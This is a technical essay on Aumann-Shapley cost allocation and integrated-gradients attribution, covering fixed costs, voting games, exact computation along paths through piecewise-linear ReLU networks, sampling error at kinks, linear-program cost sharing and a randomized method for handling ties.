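The normal rule cannot determine how to divide a fixed cost. For any positive w₁ and w₂, a fixed cost is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of a charge that starts once w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ reaches ε. The rule divides that charge in proportion to w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, so the division depends on w₁ and w₂ even though the fixed cost does not.

Mirman and colleagues reject two simple ways to divide the cost. Charging every unit the same amount violates rescaling invariance, because the result depends on the choice of unit. Charging every good the same amount violates consistency, because listing red and blue cars separately changes the total charged to cars. Generalized Integrated Gradients uses the second method when the output jumps as soon as the path leaves the baseline, dividing the jump equally among the inputs.

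Their solution weakens additivity. When the variable cost is a sum of parts, the new axiom requires only that the fixed cost can be divided among the parts so that the prices add up, with parts that have larger variable costs getting at least as much of the fixed cost as parts with smaller ones. Exactly one rule then satisfies the axioms, and it divides the fixed cost in proportion to the Aumann-Shapley shares of the variable cost. For example, if the cost is 3x₁ + x₂ + 2 and the demands are (1, 1), the variable shares are 3 and 1. Dividing the fixed cost of 2 in the same proportion adds 1.5 and 0.5, for total shares of 4.5 and 1.5.

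Dividing a jump in proportion to the continuous part's shares works less well for attribution, where shares can have opposite signs. If the continuous part of a model gives shares of 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1, scaling them to include a jump of 2 at the baseline would multiply both by 21.

Mirman and colleagues also point out that a fixed cost may disappear when one considers all the firm's options. Suppose that one technology costs 3x₁ + 2x₂ and another costs x₁ + x₂ + 9. For six units of each good, the second is cheaper and costs 21, but for fewer than three units of each, the first is cheaper. If the firm always uses the cheaper technology, its cost function has a kink where it switches but no jump at zero. The Aumann-Shapley prices are 2 and 1.5, which allocate 12 to the first good and 9 to the second. Each good has a variable cost of 6 under the second technology, so the remaining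 6 and 3 are their shares of the fixed cost. Dividing the fixed cost in proportion to variable cost would allocate 4.5 to each.

### Voting games

In a voting game, a coalition is worth 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. A voter's Shapley value is the probability of casting the decisive vote when voters join in random order. Neyman proved in 1981 that when there are many voters and each has a small share of the votes, the values in any group add up to about the group's share, provided that the quota, as a fraction of all votes, is not too near 0 or 1. A voter with twice as many votes is about twice as likely to be decisive. If group 1 has a third of the votes and group 2 the rest, their values are close to 1/3 and 2/3, as under the normal rule.

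For games f(μ(S)) with a continuum of players and a single measure μ, the symmetry argument still gives each coalition S the value f(1)μ(S), because it does not involve slopes. Aumann and Shapley proved that exactly one value exists on the space generated by such games, even if f has jumps, provided that f has bounded variation and is continuous at 0 and 1. Requiring continuity at 0 excludes fixed costs.

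Neyman and Smorodinsky (2004), in *Asymptotic Values of Vector Measure Games*, describe models of taxation and public goods in which a coalition can produce only if it wins a vote. Suppose a coalition needs half the votes and then earns the sum of its members' outputs, which is 1 when everyone joins. On the diagonal, the worth jumps by 1/2 at t = 1/2 and then rises steadily by another 1/2. The value allocates the jump in proportion to votes and the steady rise in proportion to output. A group with 10 per cent of the votes and 30 per cent of the output therefore gets 20 per cent of the total.

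Two-house legislatures such as the US Congress involve two measures, since a bill must pass both houses. Suppose one house requires 1/2 of its votes and the other 2/3. A large random sample of voters that just reaches 2/3 of the second house will already include more than 1/2 of the first. The decisive vote is therefore almost always in the second house, and in the limit its members have all the power.

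If the quotas are equal, the diagonal passes through a corner. Mertens's earlier formula covered several houses only when their quotas differed, but the later value also covers equal quotas. The first step of its construction turns an n-house vote with equal quotas into (min yᵢ + max yᵢ)/2, the same function it gives for an n-handed glove market. If the houses have separate members, each house therefore has 1/n of the power.

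Limits of finite games do not always give this answer. Suppose both quotas are 2/3, and the first house contains one bloc that is small but much larger than the random fluctuations among all the other voters. When about 2/3 of the voters have joined, the bloc is among them with probability 2/3. If it is, the first house is slightly ahead and the decisive vote is in the second. The first house therefore has only 1/3 of the power, and this remains true if the bloc shrinks while the other voters shrink much faster. If both houses consist of equally small voters, each has 1/2. With a quota of 1/2, the bloc is as likely to be present as absent, so each house has 1/2 in both cases. Neyman and Smorodinsky cite an earlier proof that the limit does not exist for two different nonatomic measures whenever the common quota is not 1/2.

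The limit provably exists if infinitely many voters have positive individual weight, each house's votes are a weighted average of two underlying measures, and no voter has positive individual weight in both measures. Under these conditions, the random path of votes in the two houses hits the corner with probability zero.

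## How can the shares be computed for a piecewise-linear network?

Along a straight path, the gradient of a network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling changes only at kinks, where a ReLU turns on or off or max pooling selects a different input. A program that finds every kink the path crosses can therefore compute integrated gradients exactly. The usual method instead averages gradients at evenly spaced points, which causes errors at kinks. If the path runs along a kink, both methods also need a rule for choosing the gradient there.

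### Finding every switch

We search the network layer by layer. The input to each unit in the first layer has the form a + bt, so it changes sign at most once, at t = −a/b. We cut the path at every such t between 0 and 1. Within each piece, the first layer's units keep their states, so the inputs to the second layer also have the form a + bt and we can repeat the step. For max pooling, we cut wherever a different entry in the window becomes the largest.

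The gradient g is constant on each final piece from t₁ to t₂, so the piece contributes (xᵢ − xᵢ′)(t₂ − t₁)gᵢ to input i's share. The share is the sum of these contributions over all pieces, so the method needs one gradient per piece.

For example, let h = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) and F = ReLU(h − x₁), with both inputs going from 0 to 1.

1. The first unit receives 3t − 1, so we cut at t = 1/3.
2. Before the cut, h = 0 and the second unit receives −t, which is never positive. After the cut it receives (3t − 1) − t = 2t − 1, so we cut again at t = 1/2.
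3. F is flat up to t = 1/2. After that its gradient is (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2), over a length of 1/2.

The shares are (0, 1), and F does rise from 0 to 1.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed this method in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* and ran it on three CIFAR10 image networks, with a black image as the baseline. They compared the exact shares with sampled shares, using enough samples for the sampled shares to add up to approximately the right total. They also counted how many samples each sampling rule needed to stay within 5 per cent of the exact shares, excluding images that needed more than 1,000.

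| Network | Average number of pieces | Average error of sampled shares | Samples for 5% error, left endpoints | Samples for 5% error, trapezoid rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 25% | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 24% | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 45% | 269 | 223 |

The number of pieces grows like dˡ in the worst case for l ReLU layers of d units each, but it is typically much lower. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) proves that, for a network with one input and random weights, the expected number of breakpoints per unit approaches 1 as the layers become wider. Sotoudeh and Thakur's program often took seconds on networks with over 60,000 units, but more than an hour on large ImageNet networks, whose max-pooling layers are very large.

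### The error from sampling across a kink

For ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact shares are (2/3, 4/3). Ten samples at the midpoints of equal steps fall at t = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. The unit is on at seven of them, so the sampled shares are (0.7, 1.4), which add up to 2.1 instead of 2. Other rules with ten steps also miss:

| Sampling rule | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|
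| Left endpoints | (0.6, 1.2) | 1.8 |
| Right endpoints | (0.7, 1.4) | 2.1 |
| Trapezoid (average of left and right) | (0.65, 1.3) | 1.95 |
| Midpoints | (0.7, 1.4) | 2.1 |

The whole error comes from the step that contains the kink. With m steps, that step has length 1/m, and the midpoint rule uses the wrong slope on at most half of it. If the slope jumps by J at the kink, the error in the average slope is at most |J|/(2m). Doubling the samples to 20 and then 40 changes the total from 2.1 to 1.95 and then 2.025, so the error halves each time. For a smooth function, the midpoint error would fall to about a quarter each time. With 30 samples, however, the kink falls exactly between two steps, so the shares are exact.

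A left-endpoint rule uses the old slope until the end of the step, so its estimate always lags behind the change and its error can reach |J|/m. The trapezoid rule removes the average lag and has the same error bound as the midpoint rule, which helps explain why it needed fewer samples on average in Sotoudeh and Thakur's test. In every network, however, they also found images for which the trapezoid rule was less accurate than either endpoint rule. When a path has thousands of kinks, many of the slope changes are small and their errors partly cancel, so a few hundred samples can be enough for a path with 14,000 pieces.

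Later work tries to place the samples better. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) chooses them to minimise an error bound based on how fast the gradient changes along the path. In a pure ReLU network, this rate is zero wherever it exists, so the bound is zero even when the actual error is not. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) concentrates samples where the output changes most, but reports only a minor effect for ordinary integrated gradients.

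*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the kinks from the model by replacing each ReLU in a network for graph-structured data, such as molecules, with z + θz², where θ is a trained parameter. With L such layers, the slopes along the path are polynomials in t of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which chooses both the sample points and their weights, integrates these exactly with 2ᴸ⁻¹ gradients, or four for a network with three layers. The shares are exact for the new model, not for the ReLU network it replaces.

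### Why a small completeness gap is not enough

Users of integrated gradients commonly increase the number of samples until the shares add up to the change in output. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that the gap between the sum of the shares and the change in output settled at around 500 samples for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and used 1,000 for Qwen. But this gap measures only the sum of the errors, and errors in different shares can cancel.

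For example, let both inputs go from 0 to 1 in

F = 100·ReLU(x₁ − 0.26) + 100·ReLU(x₂ − 0.34) − 70(x₁ + x₂).

The exact shares are 74 − 70 = 4 and 66 − 70 = −4, so the output does not change. With ten midpoint samples, each ReLU is on at seven points, so both sampled shares are 70 − 70 = 0. The completeness gap is exactly zero even though both shares are wrong. The problem is serious in trained networks too, since Sotoudeh and Thakur used the completeness gap to choose the number of samples and still found average errors of 24 to 45 per cent.

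Comparing the shares themselves at different sample sizes is a better test. With 20 midpoints, the shares in the example become 5 and −5, while the gap is still zero. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather and climate models, reports both the completeness gap and the correlation between the attributions from m steps and from 2m steps.

### Linear programs for costs

Economists have a similar method for costs that come from a linear program, which minimises a linear cost subject to linear constraints. In the transportation problem of Samet and colleagues, the constraints are the stocks at the depots and the demands at the destinations. For given demands, the solver returns the cheapest shipping plan and a dual price for each destination, the cost of supplying one more unit there. Together, the dual prices are the gradient of the cost function.

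As all demands grow in proportion, the optimal routes and the dual prices stay the same until a depot runs out or a shipment falls to zero. The solver then switches to a different set of routes, just as a ReLU switches on or off. Parametric linear programming finds these switching points in order. Samet and colleagues average the dual prices over the pieces between them, weighting each price by the length of its piece. The last piece also gives the optimal plan for the full demands, so the original problem doesn't have to be solved separately.

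Bogetoft, Hougaard and Smilgins (2016), in *Applied Cost Allocation*, use the method when the cost function itself is unknown. From data on firms' outputs and costs, they estimate the highest increasing, convex cost function that does not exceed any firm's observed cost. In their numerical example, which assumes that returns to scale never increase, a firm produces 5 units of one good and 3 of another:

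| Part of the path | Slope for good 1 | Slope for good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.77 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.77 to 1 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

The length-weighted averages, multiplied by the quantities, give cost shares of 6.49 and 1.76, which add up to the estimated cost of 8.25.

This way of estimating costs tends to create ties for the most efficient firms. Their data points are corners of the estimated cost surface, so the path from zero to such a firm can run along an edge where two flat pieces meet. Among 210 Danish waterworks, Bogetoft and colleagues found three efficient ones with more than one possible set of prices, and no inefficient ones. One of the three, Nordenskov, had a cost of 436,995 kroner to divide. The share for producing water, as opposed to distributing it, was 356,405 kroner with one set of prices and 180,151 with the other.

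They let management rank the outputs in advance and charge as much as possible to the first. They mention averaging the slopes instead, but consider it far less practical. But the average is easy to compute when there are only two pieces. The Mertens mechanism gives the midpoint, which charges 268,278 kroner to production and 168,717 to distribution.

*A Cost Allocation Framework for LP and GLP Games* (Kaleta and Toczyłowski, 2009) extends the method to any cost that comes from a linear program and to any path on which demands never fall. At a tie, it charges each agent its highest possible dual price and then scales the charges down to the right total. For max(x₁, x₂), the charges (1, 1) become (1/2, 1/2). But the scaling breaks additivity. For the capital charge max(x₁, x₂, x₃) + max(x₁, x₂) with equal demands, the highest prices are (2, 2, 1), which scale to (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). The third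 division therefore pays 0.4, but it would pay 1/3 if the firm divided the two charges separately.

### An algorithm for ties

The exact method for networks has the same gap. For max(x₁, x₂) on the diagonal, the search finds a single piece, and the gradient is undefined everywhere on it. Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof that the gradient is constant on each piece applies only where the gradient is well defined.

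The Mertens mechanism fills the gap with the average gradient just off the path in random Cauchy directions, the choice that consistency requires. We can compute such a gradient without actually leaving the path. The idea is to keep two numbers for every unit: its value v at the point on the path, and the rate r at which this value changes as we step off the path. For each piece, take the midpoint and proceed as follows:

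1. Draw an independent standard Cauchy number Xᵢ for each input, for instance as tan(π(U − 1/2)) with U uniform between 0 and 1. Give input i its value at the midpoint and the rate (xᵢ − xᵢ′)Xᵢ.
2. In a linear layer, apply the weights to both values and rates, and add the constants to the values only.
3. Open a ReLU if v is positive and close it if v is negative. If v is zero, open it if r is positive and close it otherwise. An open unit passes on v and r, and a closed unit passes on two zeros.
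4. In max pooling, pass on the entry with the largest value. If several tie, choose the one with the largest rate.
5. Keep these choices fixed and compute the gradient by ordinary backpropagation.
6. Repeat with new random numbers and average the gradients. Multiply the average by the length of the piece and by each input's change, and add up the pieces.

The algorithm works because every unit's value is exactly v + εr at a small distance ε along the chosen direction. This value has the sign of v or, if v is zero, the sign of r. The choices in steps 3 and 4 therefore match the network's state just off the path, so backpropagation returns the true gradient there.

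If v and r are both zero at a ReLU, then with probability one the unit's input stays at zero in all nearby directions. Its slopes with respect to the inputs that change are therefore zero, so it does not matter whether the unit is open or closed. Similarly, pooling entries that tie in both value and rate have the same slopes. One midpoint per piece is enough because, for a given draw, the choices stay the same throughout the piece.

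On the diagonal, the following programs give these gradients:

| Program | If X₁ > X₂ | If X₂ > X₁ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₂ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first three programs compute the maximum and now agree for every draw, not just on average. In the nested program, if X₁ > X₂, the inner ReLU passes on a value of zero and a positive rate, and the positive rate makes the outer ReLU active. Ordinary software gives this program shares of (0, 1), and softplus gives it (1/3, 2/3). The last program computes x₁, and x₂ correctly gets a share of zero.

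Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, use the same idea to find a single valid gradient at a kink. They pick a random direction and use the value and its rate of change in that direction to choose each branch of the program. Any continuous distribution of directions works, because they do not average over directions. They require that first-order information determines which branch the program takes just off the point. A ReLU that tests whether z ≥ 0 meets this condition, but one that tests whether z³ ≥ 0 does not, because z³ has slope zero at the kink.

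### The cost of averaging

Kakade and Lee prove that their method takes at most six times as long as evaluating the function. With P pieces and N draws per piece, the tie algorithm therefore takes at most about as long as 6PN evaluations of the network, plus the time to find the pieces. A piece on which no unit is tied needs only one gradient.

An older approach, lexicographic differentiation, takes derivatives in several directions one after another. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* explains that these derivatives satisfy an exact chain rule. But Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, note that the extra computation can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, which makes the method impractical for images. Using a single random direction avoids this extra computation because such a direction almost never lies along a further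 kink.

The shares from each draw add up to the correct total, as they do for any choice from the Clarke subdifferential, so only the split varies between draws. For max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2), the share of x₁ is 1/3, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.047 after 100 draws and 0.005 after 10,000. The averages converge even though the rates are Cauchy variables, which have no mean, because the rates only determine which gradient is used, and the gradients are bounded.

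Using each draw X together with its opposite, −X, reduces the error. Where exactly two linear pieces meet, as in the image with two identical patches, X and −X select different pieces, so a single pair gives the exact answer.

Listing all the linear pieces that meet at a tie would make random draws unnecessary, but it can be very slow. Bolte and colleagues prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has a gradient at a given point is NP-hard, and so is finding two different members of its Clarke subdifferential, so no known algorithm does either in polynomial time. Random draws do not need to find every piece. They may miss a piece that few directions reach, but such a piece has little weight in the average, so missing it matters only if its slopes are very large.

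Rounding is a more practical problem. The algorithm must detect when a value is zero, but a tied unit may receive 10⁻⁸ instead because the computer added the same numbers in a different order. The rounding error would then break the tie, as it can in ordinary software. A program can treat values below a small tolerance as zero, but it will also split credit between patches that differ by less than the tolerance.
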